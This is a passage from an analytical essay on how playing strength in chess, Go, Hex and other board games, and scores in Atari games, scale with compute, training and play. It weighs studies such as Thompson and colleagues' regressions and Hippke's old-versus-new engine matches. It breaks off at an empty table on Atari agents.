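All these experiments vary the compute of one program, but Thompson and colleagues compared programs from different decades. They covered programs from the Bernstein program of 1957 to Komodo 13.1, which played in the 2019 World Computer Chess Championship. For the years until 2006 they used ratings from games against people, and for later years they used ratings from championship games between programs. They measured compute in positions per second.

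Thompson and colleagues found that, across 31 programs, each tenfold increase in compute was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points (standard error 16), or 73 per doubling. They say in one passage that compute grew by a factor of 10⁸ in total, and in another that it grew by a factor of 140. At the 38% a year they measured, it would grow by a factor of about 5 × 10⁸ over the 62 years, so the figure of 140 can't cover the same period. Spending on hardware peaked with Deep Blue in 1996 and 1997 and has fallen since, but compute kept growing because chips became cheaper.

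The straight line accounts for 88% of the variation in ratings (R² = 0.88). That figure measures how closely the programs lie to the line, not how much of their improvement compute caused, but Thompson and colleagues attribute the other 12% to everything except compute, such as better algorithms. They support the causal reading with engineers' own experiments, which do show that more compute helps. The Deep Blue team forecast a gain of 200 points per tenfold increase in compute, close to the 242 that Thompson and colleagues found, but the forecast was for one design on faster hardware, while the 242 points also include gains from six decades of new designs.

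Thompson and colleagues also fitted a power law directly to the Elo ratings, which gave an exponent of 0.05, and the R² dropped to 0.80. The exponent has no clear meaning because Elo has no natural zero.

They repeated the exercise for the board game Go and for three practical uses of computing:

| Domain | Cases | Change per tenfold compute | R² | Yearly growth of compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
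| Chess | 31 | +242 Elo | 0.88 | 38% |
| Go | 104 | +246 Elo | 0.49 | 95% |
| Temperature forecast, 3 days ahead | 22 | −0.33 °F error | 0.94 | 51% |
| Protein structure prediction | 5 | +6.7 points out of 100 | 0.87 | 145% |
| Oil drilling by BP | 33 | +43 percentage points in success rate | 0.85 | 70% |

The slope for Go is almost the same as the one for chess, but Go programs scatter much more widely around the line. Search methods for Go improved greatly in 2006, and the fit can't separate the effect of that improvement from the effect of compute. Go ratings rose by 84 points a year, more than twice as fast as chess ratings, mainly because compute grew much faster in Go.

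The fit is tightest for weather forecasting, and better forecasts require much more computation for a physical reason. Forecasters divide the atmosphere into blocks, and halving each block's length, width and height takes eight times the computation. Between 1972 and 2017, the average error of the three-day temperature forecast in the United States fell from 5.8 °F to 3.0 °F.

The other two results are much weaker. Thompson and colleagues reviewed around 200 papers on protein structure but could extract compute figures for only five systems. In oil exploration, they dropped three of the four companies they had planned to study because they lacked usable data, which left only BP. The BP figure also applies only after removing a trend of 14 percentage points a year, since drilling gets harder as companies exhaust the easy sites. A success rate can't rise by 43 points more than twice, so the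 relation can't hold indefinitely.

### Why the line stays straight while each curve bends

A single program gains less from each successive doubling of computing power, but the historical line has no obvious bend. The 31 programs fall about 180 points from the line on average (the residual standard error), which is enough scatter that it could hide a gentle curve.

The larger reason is that the historical line combines many programs, taking one point from each program's curve, usually on the hardware of that program's own day. Programmers test their work on the computers they have and keep the changes that win more games on them. When computers get faster, the next program uses techniques that used to be too slow. Each program's curve flattens, but its successor starts from a higher point and can make better use of the new machines.

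Stockfish 12 began using a small neural network to score positions, which was a large improvement on modern computers but would not have helped on a slow enough one. *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes* compares Stockfish 13 with and without the network. Below about 700 to 800 nodes per move, the older hand-written scoring was as good or sometimes better, and it ran about twice as fast. With very large searches, the network version matched the older one while examining only a sixteenth as many nodes.

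Faster hardware also helps during development. Kominek points out that the Stockfish team builds its program on what is effectively a supercomputer, although most people run it on laptops and phones. Hippke adds that most tests during development use very fast games, because nobody can play thousands of long ones after every change. Programmers therefore improve the program mainly at the search sizes they can test, which for Stockfish are a few million nodes per move. Those sizes increase as computers get faster.

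A rough calculation suggests that a chess program nobody improved would at first keep up with the historical average gain of 37.6 points a year on faster hardware alone, then fall steadily behind. If compute grows 38% a year, it doubles about every 26 months. At that rate, Belle's 100 points per doubling would give 46 points a year, but Stockfish 14's 21 to 61 points per doubling would give only 10 to 28.

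## How much of chess progress came from better software

Part of the historical gain in chess ratings came from better software. Estimates of its share range from 12% to 77%, partly because researchers have asked different questions.

### Christiano's two matches

In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), the AI researcher Paul Christiano offered up to $10,000 for an experiment that would separate the contributions of software and hardware. He measures a program's quality by the compute it needs to play at a fixed level. The result depends on the level chosen, because modern programs use techniques, such as Stockfish's neural network, that help only in large searches.

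Christiano therefore attributes progress to three factors: better software, bigger computers, and software that is better adapted to bigger computers. To separate them, he proposed two matches between an old program and a new one:

- On the old program's original hardware, how little compute does the new program need to win?
- On the new program's hardware, how much compute does the old program need to win?

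Suppose the new program needs 1% of the old machine's compute to match the old program, while the old program needs 10,000 times the new machine's compute to match the new one. Software has then improved 100-fold at the old level of compute and 10,000-fold at the modern level, and the extra factor of 100 comes from adaptation to bigger computers. Christiano adds that the comparison on old hardware may understate what programmers could achieve there, since they have mostly stopped writing for such small machines.

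He suggested the version of Fritz that won the 1995 world computer championship as the old program, and a recent version of Stockfish as the new one. Both would have the same amount of memory when they played on the old hardware.

### Stockfish on the computers of the 1990s

*Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020) estimated how well a newer chess program would play on old hardware, using about 10,000 games between Stockfish 8, slower copies of it and several older programs. Stockfish 8 played at Kasparov's level, which Hippke took as 2850 points, when slowed to roughly the speed of a 100 MHz Intel 486, a home-computer chip from 1994. IBM needed a supercomputer to beat Kasparov in 1997, three years after that chip appeared.

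Hippke simulated a 486 by limiting the number of nodes Stockfish could search. He converted the limits into years using general speed ratings for old chips, and left the memory at a modern size. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, he used measured speeds of Stockfish on old chips instead, which moved the date when it could have matched Kasparov on a PC to 1997. Ordinary PC programs reached Kasparov's level only in about 2006, so on this estimate better software was worth nearly ten years of hardware progress.

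However, his own measurements seem to support the earlier date. A 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 ran Stockfish 8 at 6,200 positions a second, or about 140,000 positions in the 22.5 seconds per move that he assumes. His results give Stockfish 8 a rating of about 2977 when it searches that many positions. The date is therefore uncertain by several years, even before allowing for the doubtful match between program and human ratings.

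### Old programs on new computers

Running an old program on new hardware was harder. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (Hippke, 2021) reports that early versions of Fritz can't communicate with modern testing software. Hippke tried Rebel 6, a strong program of the 1990s, but it lost all 1,000 games to Stockfish. The gap between the two programs is therefore large, but its size can't be estimated from a match in which one side lost every game.

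He then compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. Over those eight years, the speed of a good desktop chip rose about eightfold, from 10 million to 78 million positions a second. Stockfish 3 gained 189 Elo points with eight times as much compute, but it needed about 32 times as much to match Stockfish 13.

Those games lasted 30 seconds or less, and Hippke considered 100 games enough for a useful result. If half of 100 games are draws, the margin of error is about 50 points either way. He also reversed the comparison, cutting Stockfish 13's search until it was level with Stockfish 3. That gave a factor of about 30, but from only ten games.

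Hippke concluded that compute explains 30% to 50% of the progress. He divided the 189 points gained from faster hardware by two estimates of the gap between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13, 631 points in the Stockfish team's own tests and 379 on CCRL's list. But both estimates compare the versions on equal hardware, so they leave out the hardware gain. The full advance, from Stockfish 3 on a 2013 chip to Stockfish 13 on a 2021 chip, is the software gap plus the 189 points. Compute's share is therefore 23% (189/820) with the team's figure or 33% (189/568) with CCRL's. Counting in doublings gives a similar share, 38%, because hardware contributed three doublings and software five.

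The Stockfish team's figure of 631 points is two thirds larger than CCRL's 379 because testing a program against its own older versions inflates the gain. A 631-point lead predicts a score of 97%, and a 379-point lead predicts 90%. Two versions of a program share much of their code and evaluate most positions alike, so a version that searches a little deeper can often exploit its predecessor's mistakes. Against an unrelated program, many other differences also affect the result, and the same improvement probably counts for less. Developers add to the inflation by keeping changes that beat the previous version, whether or not those changes would help against other programs.

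Hippke later tested Rebel 6 again on a rented server. In 1,911 games against Stockfish 13, Rebel drew 18 and lost the rest, which put it about 941 ± 63 rating points behind. Taking Stockfish's rating as 3630, he estimated Rebel's rating on the server at 2689, compared with 2415 on a 90 MHz Pentium. About 200 times as much compute had therefore added 274 points, or 23% of the 1,215-point gap between Rebel on the Pentium and Stockfish on the server, which leaves 77% for software.

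The 274 points amount to 36 per doubling, which is low for a program of that strength. This may be because Stockfish's rating came from CCRL and Rebel's old rating from the SSDF. If the two scales differ by 100 points, compute's share could be as low as 16% or as high as 28%.

Hippke also found that Rebel had to search 16 million positions per move to match the strength of Stockfish 13 searching 20,000. That is 800 times as many, though he describes the match as approximate.

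### Grace's six areas

Grace's 2013 study, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, attributes a somewhat smaller share of progress to software. It covers logic puzzles, board games, the factoring of large numbers, physics simulations, planning problems and machine learning. Grace found that gains from software were roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware, so software's share was roughly a third to a half. Most of the improvement came in small steps, and progress looked fairly smooth over several years.

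Grace usually estimated software's contribution by subtracting an estimate of hardware's contribution from the total improvement. Chess ratings had risen by about 50 points a year for four decades, and hardware could plausibly account for half of the gain, although the estimates were very noisy. David Levy and Monty Newborn had credited hardware with 200 points for each extra ply that the best programs searched between 1978 and 1989. Grace objects that this would leave almost none of the improvement over those 11 years to be explained by software.

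Ratings on equal hardware show that software improved. On CCRL's list in 2013, Rybka 4.1 was about 200 points above Rybka 1.1, the best program of 2006. Komodo, the highest-rated program on the same number of processors, was 256 points above Rybka 1.1. Almost all of that gain came in the jump of 2008, so it is weak evidence of the usual rate of improvement.

Go programs improved by about one stone a year for three decades. A stone is a handicap of one extra piece, which the weaker player places on the board before the game. Doubling the compute added about 100 Elo points in the middle of the range and less at higher levels, which is again consistent with hardware contributing about half of the improvement. Better programs could also reach the same strength with much less search. In a 2008 experiment, the leading program MoGo played about as well with 64 simulated games per move as the weaker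 program FatMan did with 1,024.

Grace points out that some of her other evidence is less reliable. The physics examples come from a report arguing for more funding, and people tend to publish the histories of algorithms that improved quickly. She recommended running old programs on modern hardware, which Hippke tried eight years later.

### Why a regression can't separate the two

Thompson and colleagues' regression, in which compute explains 88% of the variation in chess ratings, seems to leave only 12% for software. But compute is the only input in that regression. Suppose that ratings also depend on software, which adds b points a year:

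R = a × log₁₀(C) + b × t + constant

Here C is compute, a is the gain per tenfold step and t is the year. Compute for chess grew by 0.14 of a tenfold step a year, so ratings rise by 0.14a + b points a year. The observed rise of 37.6 points fixes that sum but not its two parts:

| Gain per tenfold step in compute | Points a year from compute | Points a year from software | Compute's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
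| 242 | 33.9 | 3.7 | 90% |
| 134 | 18.8 | 18.8 | 50% |
| 70 | 9.8 | 27.8 | 26% |

All three rows of the table predict the same ratings in every year. Leaving software out of a regression adds its whole contribution to the slope for compute, which becomes 37.6/0.14, or about 269 points per tenfold increase in compute. Thompson and colleagues measured 242, which is compatible with all three rows.

Real programs don't follow the trend exactly. One with unusually little compute for its year could help separate the two inputs, but few such programs exist. In Thompson and colleagues' data, the year alone accounts for 88% of the variation in the logarithm of compute, the same figure as for ratings. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of ways to measure the returns to research, gives a rule of thumb that when two inputs have a correlation of ρ, the effective sample size for separating them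 is multiplied by 1 − ρ². Here ρ² is 0.88, so the 31 rated programs provide about as much information as four programs whose compute was unrelated to their date.

The answer also depends on what counts as compute. Thompson and colleagues say in their conclusion that compute's contribution implicitly includes the changes to algorithms needed to use it. By that definition, adapting programs to bigger computers counts as compute, but in Hippke's comparisons of old and new programs it counts as software.

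### Why there is no single software share

Even a perfect experiment may not give a single figure for software's share of the progress, because better software can increase the benefit of better hardware. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, tested this by running old and new SAT solvers on an old and a new computer. A SAT solver searches for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, or proves that none exist. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The table gives the average number solved by three old solvers and by three new ones.

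| | Computer from 1999 | Computer from 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Programs from 1996–2003 | 53 | 80 |
| Programs from 2016–2019 | 94 | 191 |

The new computer let the old programs solve 27 more problems and the new programs solve 97 more. The total gain from upgrading both was 138 problems. Hardware gets credit for 27 of these, or 20%, if we upgrade the computer first, but 97, or 70%, if we upgrade the programs first. Both calculations are correct. New hardware alone adds 27 problems and new software alone adds 41, while the remaining 70 require both.

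In chess, too, the relative importance of software and hardware depends on the level of play. Christiano used Hippke's graphs to compare the 1995 Fritz with Stockfish 8. Modern software would have let a team win the 1995 championship with about a fiftieth of the compute, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by much more than a factor of 1,000. Hardware therefore mattered more for winning in 1995, but software mattered far more for reaching the level of 2015, because Fritz could hardly have reached it with any realistic amount of compute.

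Grace's data on logic puzzles follow a similar pattern. She compared the best times for types of random problem that appeared in competitions two years apart. Types that had taken less than a second took 57% longer on average in the later competition, but those that had taken more than 100 seconds took 88% less time. Programmers had been working on the hard problems, so someone who measured only the easy ones would conclude that software had got worse.

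Compute's share of the progress should also be smaller over longer periods, because hardware progress helps an old program less and less while the software gap grows with each new release. Hippke puts compute's share at about 50% over ten years and 22% over 25. However, the 50% comes from the calculation that left out the hardware gain. With that gain included, compute's share over the eight years from Stockfish 3 to Stockfish 13 was 23% to 38%, not clearly different from the 23% in the Rebel comparison. These experiments are too rough to measure the expected decline.

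### Compute spent before the game

All these comparisons count the compute a program uses during a game and leave out the compute its developers used to build it. Training Stockfish 13's neural network takes far more compute than running it for one move. When Hippke matched Stockfish 13 against Rebel 6, he counted the benefit of that training as software progress.

Christiano wanted to exclude any knowledge that took more compute to produce than developers could have used in the old program's time. A clear example is endgame tables, which store the precomputed correct result for every position with only a few pieces left. Hippke puts the tables for up to seven pieces at 140 terabytes and their value at about 50 Elo points. He left them out of his tests but kept Stockfish 13's neural network. Christiano chose Stockfish 8 for the comparison with Fritz partly because it has no such network.

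In a 2025 forum discussion, the user mclane asked whether the use of graphics processors was a software jump or a hardware jump, since neural networks would have achieved much less without them. A commenter on Christiano's question made a similar point about Go, arguing that Go programs improved so much mainly because new hardware made neural networks practical, while the underlying search methods were already fairly old. As with the 70 logic puzzles, hardware and software were both necessary, so there is no natural way to divide the gain between them.

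Testing also uses a lot of compute. Stockfish's developers test changes on Fishtest, a system that spreads games over many computers. *Estimating Idea Production* reports that the number of completed tests per day grew by 23% a year, while the program's efficiency grew by 55% a year. Efficiency here is the inverse of the compute Stockfish needs to play at a fixed strength, with a gain of 99 Elo points treated as equivalent to doubling compute. The efficiency figure includes a large jump in 2020, when Stockfish adopted its neural network.

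The study found some evidence that Stockfish improves faster when its developers run more tests (p = 0.004). In its preferred model, 1% more growth in testing is associated with about 0.8% more growth in efficiency in the long run. Dividing the two growth rates would give 2.4%. People could also be contributing more computer time because the program is improving quickly. If testing does speed up progress, some of the apparent software gain on a fixed machine came from the faster computers that developers used for testing.

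## Go and other board games learned by self-play

Traditional chess programs use most of their compute during play. The programs that surpassed people at Go used a great deal of theirs in training, so measurements of progress in Go have to separate training compute from the compute used during play.

### From 1970 to AlphaGo Zero

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 board and score points by surrounding the other side's stones. After each side has made one move, there are 400 possible positions in chess and about 130,000 in Go. Thompson and colleagues start their record with Albert Zobrist's 1970 dissertation. In 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that a computer might need another hundred years to beat people.

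Programmers could not simply copy their chess methods to Go. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that hand-written scoring rules failed because the worth of a group of stones depends on the whole board. Grace estimates that Go programs still improved by about one stone a year, but from a very low level.

In 2006, programmers replaced the scoring rule with Monte Carlo tree search, which plays many quick random games from a position to the end and uses the share of wins to estimate the position's value. If the program wins 70 of 100 random games after move A but only 40 of 100 after move B, it plays more of its remaining games from A and the replies to A. The new programs soon played at 1 dan, an advanced amateur grade, on a small 9×9 board. They later stalled below professional strength.

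AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, added neural networks to this search. A policy network proposed promising moves, and a value network scored the positions they led to. DeepMind trained the networks first on human games and then by trial and error. According to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), AlphaGo examined several orders of magnitude fewer positions than Deep Blue. In 2015 it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0, the first time a program had beaten a professional without a handicap. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, used a single network and learned without any human games.

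### Was AlphaGo a break in the trend?

Go programs gained an average of 84 Elo points a year in Thompson and colleagues' data. AI Impacts searched the chess record for sudden leaps equal to ten or more years of progress at the usual rate. In Go, a leap of that size would be at least 840 points beyond the expected gain.

AlphaGo's ratings seem to pass that test. *Learning to Play* (2026) ranks the version that beat Fan Hui in 2015 at professional 5 dan out of 9, below the best humans. Thompson and colleagues rate AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, at 5135 points and the best human player, Shin Jinseo, at 3800. AlphaGo therefore gained at least 1,335 points in two years. At the usual rate it would have gained 168, so the excess equals about 14 years of progress.

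However, people would score only about one point in 2,000 games against a player rated 1,335 points above them, so a rating of 5135 must come from games between programs. Such ratings tend to be too high when the programs are versions of one another. In chess, the Stockfish team's own tests showed a gain two thirds larger than an independent rating list did. If AlphaGo Zero's lead were inflated by the same proportion, the excess would fall to seven or eight years.

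The argument that AlphaGo succeeded because of computing power starts from Thompson and colleagues' estimate that it used about 7,500 times as much as Deep Blue. They count each of AlphaGo's 2,248 chips as 16 processors, which gives 75 times Deep Blue's 480, and assume each processor is 100 times as fast. The estimate is probably low, since one of Google's specialised AI chips has about 65,000 multiplying units. But a 7,500-fold increase over 19 years is growth of 60% a year, slower than the yearly doubling they found for Go programs in general, so the estimate is not evidence of a jump in computing power.

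They also report that the compute of Go programs has grown a hundred-billion-fold since 1990, which fits a jump better than steady growth. At one doubling a year, that growth would take until about 2026, four years after their study. Both figures could be right if the newest programs used far more compute than the fitted trend predicts.

The evidence for a change of method is stronger. At the average of 246 points per tenfold increase in compute, a gain of 1,335 points would have required over 250,000 times as much compute within two years. *Learning to Play* also reports that each of AlphaGo's networks contributed significantly, and that running the program on a cluster of machines added only about 200 points, less than two and a half years of ordinary progress.

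However, the cluster test covers only compute used during play, because the single-machine version used the same trained networks. Thompson and colleagues measure compute in operations per second, so their data don't reflect long training runs. AlphaGo was probably a break in the trend over time, most likely because its method let Go programs benefit from large amounts of training compute.

### How a program trains on its own games

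AlphaGo Zero's successor, AlphaZero, learned chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go. Its network takes a position and gives a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. A tree search then tests these first impressions. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, gives the rule for choosing which move to explore next. The search picks the move with the highest value of

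Q + 1.5 × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the move's average result so far, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. P is the network's probability for the move, n is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the number of visits to the position.

Suppose the search has visited a position 100 times. It has tried move A 60 times, with an average result of 0.10 and a network probability of 50%, so A gets a score of 0.10 + 0.12 = 0.22. It has tried move B only five times, with an average of 0.05 and a probability of 20%, so B gets 0.05 + 0.50 = 0.55. The search tries B next. If B turns out badly, its average falls and the search goes back to A.

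The network then learns from the search. If it gave move A a probability of 50%, but the search spent 20% of its visits on A and 70% on B, training shifts the network's probabilities towards those shares. Training also corrects the network's estimate of who was winning, using the game's result. The improved network guides the search in the next games, the search improves on its choices again, and the cycle repeats.

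Braun trained a chess program from random play in two and a half days on one machine with eight graphics processors, using 3.25 million games. Playing without any search, the finished network had a rating of 1658 against limited versions of Stockfish 13. These are its ratings with search:

| Searches per move | Rating | Gain from the last tenfold step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 2456 | – |
| 1,000 | 2925 | 469 |
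| 10,000 | 3114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3251 | 137 |

Each rating comes from 100 games and has a margin of error of about 50 points. Adding computing power during play brings steeply diminishing returns, as it did for Houdini 3, even though this program learned to judge positions rather than being programmed to.

### Hex on seven board sizes

Jones measured how playing strength grows with training compute. He chose Hex because a larger board makes the game harder without changing the rules. An existing program, MoHex, plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, so he could set perfect play at a rating of zero. He trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, ranging in size from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. He saved 2,800 snapshots of these networks at different stages of training. Each snapshot played 1,024 games against every other snapshot for the same board size.

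On every board, the best rating available for a given amount of training compute starts flat, at the level of random play. It then rises in a straight line against the logarithm of compute and flattens out at perfect play. For an n×n board and C operations of training, the rising part is

rating = 510 × log₁₀(C) − 430 × n − 4,400

In Jones's experiments with the board game Hex, each tenfold increase in training compute adds about 510 Elo points. Making the board one step larger lowers the rating by 430 points, and making up the difference takes 10^(430/510), or about seven times as much compute. Training to perfect play takes about 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations on a 3×3 board and 1.6 × 10¹⁶ on a 9×9 board, over 100,000 times as many. The 9×9 training took just under three hours on a single graphics card. The line fitted to small boards also predicted the results on larger ones, and the error shrank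 with each board size that Jones added to the fit.

Since Elo ratings can mislead when players can't be ranked consistently, Jones also rated every snapshot by its games against one top program. The results were noisier but had the same shape. The slope rose to 600 points per tenfold increase in computation, and each increase in board size multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by almost ten instead of seven. His fitted line shows the gap between random and perfect play growing by 270 points with each increase in board size. His summary figure of 500 looks wrong, because 270 agrees much better with the gap of 2,000 points he reports for the 9×9 board.

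Jones notes that a program with twice its opponent's training compute wins about two thirds of the time. He compares this to a contest in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has compute, and the highest number wins. Each player's chance of winning is proportional to its compute, which gives a slope of exactly 400 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses the same slope as the reference for independent attempts at a task. The slope Jones measured in Hex is steeper and implies that a program with twice the compute should win about 70% of its games, so extra training helped more than the same number of extra random draws would have. The historical slopes for chess and Go are about 245 points, well below the 400-point reference.

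Jones found that ten times the training compute replaces about 15 times the compute at play. Because this is a ratio, each further tenfold increase in training saves less compute per move. If a 9×9 program trained with 10¹⁵ operations has to examine 450 positions per move to reach a certain rating, one trained with 10¹⁶ needs only 30, and one trained with 10¹⁷ only two. A network that can play perfectly on this board uses about half a million operations per position. The first increase therefore adds 9 × 10¹⁵ training operations and saves 2.1 × 10⁸ per move, so it reduces total compute after about 43 million moves. The second adds ten times as many training operations but saves only 28 positions per move. It reduces total compute only after more than six billion moves, so heavy training makes sense for a program that will play a great deal.

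### Connect Four, Pentago and the games where bigger networks lose

Neumann and Gros looked for the same pattern in Connect Four and Pentago, in which players try to get five in a row on a board whose quarters rotate. They trained over 2,000 programs, repeating each setting six times. In both games, playing strength followed a power law in training compute with an exponent of 0.55, so each tenfold increase in compute added 220 Elo points. When they trained long enough that compute was not the limit, strength grew as network size to the power of 0.88 in Connect Four and 0.87 in Pentago, or about 350 points for a network ten times as large. The close match is surprising because a player can have up to 288 possible moves in Pentago but at most seven in Connect Four.

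The two laws together give the best network size for a given amount of compute. If strength is proportional to both N^0.88 and C^0.55, where N is the network size and C is the compute, then N has to grow as C^(0.55/0.88), or about C^0.62. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the network about four times as large and use the remaining compute to train it for longer.

By this rule, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero had networks up to 100 times too small for the compute DeepMind used on them. Both programs improved very little late in training, as expected of undersized networks. But Neumann and Gros caution that Go and chess are much larger games and that DeepMind used a different type of network. A small network also runs faster, which matters when each move has a time limit.

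They could not explain why their slope is less than half the slope in Hex. Jones made his networks deeper as well as wider, while theirs always had the same depth, so the difference may come from the networks rather than the games.

The law failed in Oware, an African game in which players capture seeds from a row of pits. The slope was only about 150 points per tenfold step, and beyond a certain size, larger networks played worse than smaller ones. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, found the same reversal in checkers. The Oware programs had not reached perfect play, since others trained with different settings got higher ratings.

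Their explanation is based on the positions a network sees in training. In Connect Four, the board can fill up in so many ways that any one final position is rare. In Oware and checkers, players remove pieces until the board is nearly empty, so the same few endings recur. Large networks have enough capacity to learn these endings, which hardly matter because a simple search can solve them. As the largest Oware network trained, its errors on late positions kept falling. Its errors on openings, which decide who wins, fell at first and then rose again, so it seems to have forgotten what it had learned about them.

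This explanation is still tentative, because leaving late positions out of the training data doesn't fix the problem. If it is right, the reversal should not occur in chess and Go, since their games usually end with many pieces still on the board.

### One rule, several slopes

In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained programs on two single-player video games, the space shooter Starpilot and the survival game Craftax. To get Elo ratings, they gave two programs the same 1,024 levels and counted the higher score on each level as a win. Ratings rose by 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax for each tenfold increase in training compute.

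Zheng and colleagues then extended both lines to 100 times the largest budget used in the fit, and the programs fell about 80 points short of the predicted value in each game. They regard this as a good prediction. The shortfall may also be an early sign that the trend is flattening, because the last tenfold increase in budget added only about 210 points in Starpilot and 123 in Craftax when the network sizes came from the same rule.

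| Game | What grows tenfold | Elo gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chess, programs of 1957–2019 | Compute at play | 242 |
| Go, programs since 1990 | Compute at play | 246 |
| Hex | Training compute | 500–600 |
| Connect Four and Pentago | Training compute | 220 |
| Oware | Training compute | about 150 |
| Starpilot and Craftax | Training compute | 241 and 224 |

Learned systems follow the log-linear rule that fits the history of chess, but only between random play and the point where they approach perfect play or their training goes wrong. Their slopes differ by a factor of about four. Several fall between 220 and 246 points, probably by coincidence. The figures for chess and Go compare programs from different decades and include gains from better software, while each of the others describes a single training method.

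Researchers therefore can't use the slope from one game to forecast another. Jones's results suggest measuring the slope on a smaller version of the same game, where training takes little compute. This worked in Hex because the slope stayed the same as the board grew.

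## Arcade games: scores and the amount of play needed to reach them

Researchers who train programs on Atari games usually report how much each program played, so the effect of data is more directly visible in arcade games than in board games. They measure play in frames, the game's screen images, which appear 60 times a second. Between 2015 and 2020, the best scores grew exponentially, but the amount of play used to reach them grew even faster.

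### From console games to a standard test

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) presented free software that lets a program play games written for the Atari 2600, a console from 1977. The program receives the screen as an image of 160 by 210 pixels and chooses one of 18 joystick actions. The software tracks the score and signals when the game is over. The console had 128 bytes of working memory, so a modern computer can run a game at up to 6,000 frames a second, or 100 times normal speed.

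Bellemare and colleagues wanted to test whether one method could learn many different tasks. Atari games suited this purpose because they vary a lot, challenge human players, and come from outside AI research, so nobody had designed them to favour a particular method. The researchers adjusted their programs on five games and tested them on 50 others. Their learning programs mostly relied on hand-designed descriptions of the screen, such as which colours appeared in which part of it. In 40 of the 55 games, learning programs beat simple strategies such as playing at random or repeating one action.

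Programs that looked ahead did far better than programs that learned. The software can save a game and restore it, so a program can try several moves before committing to one, as a chess program does. In Asterix, a tree search scored 290,700 points, while the best learning program scored 987. But the search took about 15 seconds to choose each action, and real-time play required 12 actions a second. Later research concentrated on programs that learn.

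### How DQN learns

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced the deep Q-network, or DQN, which learns from the screen image without hand-designed descriptions. The paper covered seven games. According to Dorner, a 2015 version covered 49, and another team soon added eight more to make the 57 that researchers have used as the standard set ever since.

In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) learns by trial and error from rewards, which in Atari are points. DQN's neural network takes the last few screens and estimates, for each possible action, how many points the agent will earn from then on. After each action, training moves the estimate towards a target:

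target = points just earned + γ × highest estimate on the next screen

The discount γ is slightly below 1, so later points count for less. Suppose the network's estimate for moving left is 8. The agent moves left and earns 1 point, and the best action on the next screen has an estimate of 10. With γ = 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9, and training raises the estimate from 8 towards that value. Over many updates, the estimates for earlier actions also come to reflect the points they made possible.

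The agent usually picks the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes it picks one at random, which lets it discover better ones. It also stores its experiences and trains on random samples of them, because consecutive screens look almost alike and the network would learn little from seeing them in order. Storing experiences also lets the agent use each one for several updates. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) sampled some experiences more often than others instead of sampling uniformly, and the resulting agent outperformed the original on 41 of 49 games.

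### Faster machines, more play and higher scores

DQN trained on 200 million frames per game in 2015, and the most ambitious project of 2020 used 90 billion. Dorner estimates that the number of frames doubled about every seven months. At 60 frames a second, 200 million frames is 38.6 days of play and 90 billion is 47.6 years (his text gives the first figure in hours, which must be a mistake).

Agents could play this much because many copies of a game can run at once, much faster than normal. DQN took 9.5 days to process its 200 million frames. In 2018, the agents Ape-X and R2D2 each ran for five days on hundreds of processor cores, processing 23 billion and 38 billion frames respectively. In 2019, DeepMind's MuZero processed 20 billion frames in 12 hours, a rate 1,900 times that of DQN. MuZero plans with a learned model of the game and ran on tens of specialised AI chips.

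Dorner then compared the best scores with and without a limit on play. He rated each agent by the median of its 57 human-normalised scores, where 100% matches a professional games tester. The best median doubled every 12 months with no limit on training frames, and every 23 months among agents trained on 200 million frames. He concluded that roughly half of the progress came from more play and the rest from better algorithms and more compute per frame.

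Dorner doesn't put a number on the return to extra frames, but his trends imply one. The following arithmetic is a rough estimate and not a result of his study. Without a limit, the median score doubles once a year. At a fixed number of frames it doubles 12/23, or 0.52, times a year, which leaves 0.48 of a doubling for the extra frames. Frames double 12/7, or 1.71, times a year, so the exponent is

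(1 − 0.52) / 1.71 = 0.28

The median score would then grow as the number of frames to the power of 0.28, so ten times the frames would give about 1.9 times the score. Scores therefore rise much less than proportionally with the amount of play, although they grew exponentially over time.

This estimate assumes a power law and the same rate of algorithmic improvement at large budgets as at 200 million frames. It also assumes that the best scores came from the agents that played most, which is only roughly true, since MuZero reached a higher median score with 20 billion frames than R2D2 did with almost twice as many. Counting growth in frames only from DQN's 200 million to MuZero's 20 billion raises the exponent to 0.34. More frames also take more compute to process, so the exponent measures the combined return to frames and compute. Dorner calls the slopes of his score trends fairly uncertain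 because so few agents set records.

Measuring one agent at two points in training avoids some of these problems. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) reports a median of 848% for the agent MEME at 200 million frames and 1,185% at a billion. Five times the frames raised the score by 40%, which gives an exponent of 0.21. At that rate, ten times the frames would give only 1.6 times the score.

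The trend at 200 million frames continued past the end of Dorner's data. The table combines his figure for MuZero with figures from Kapturowski and colleagues and from Fan's *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021). The last entry, GDI, is an agent that Fan, Xiao and Huang created and tested themselves (*GDI*, 2021).

| Agent | First published | Median score at 200 million frames |
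| --- | --- | --- |
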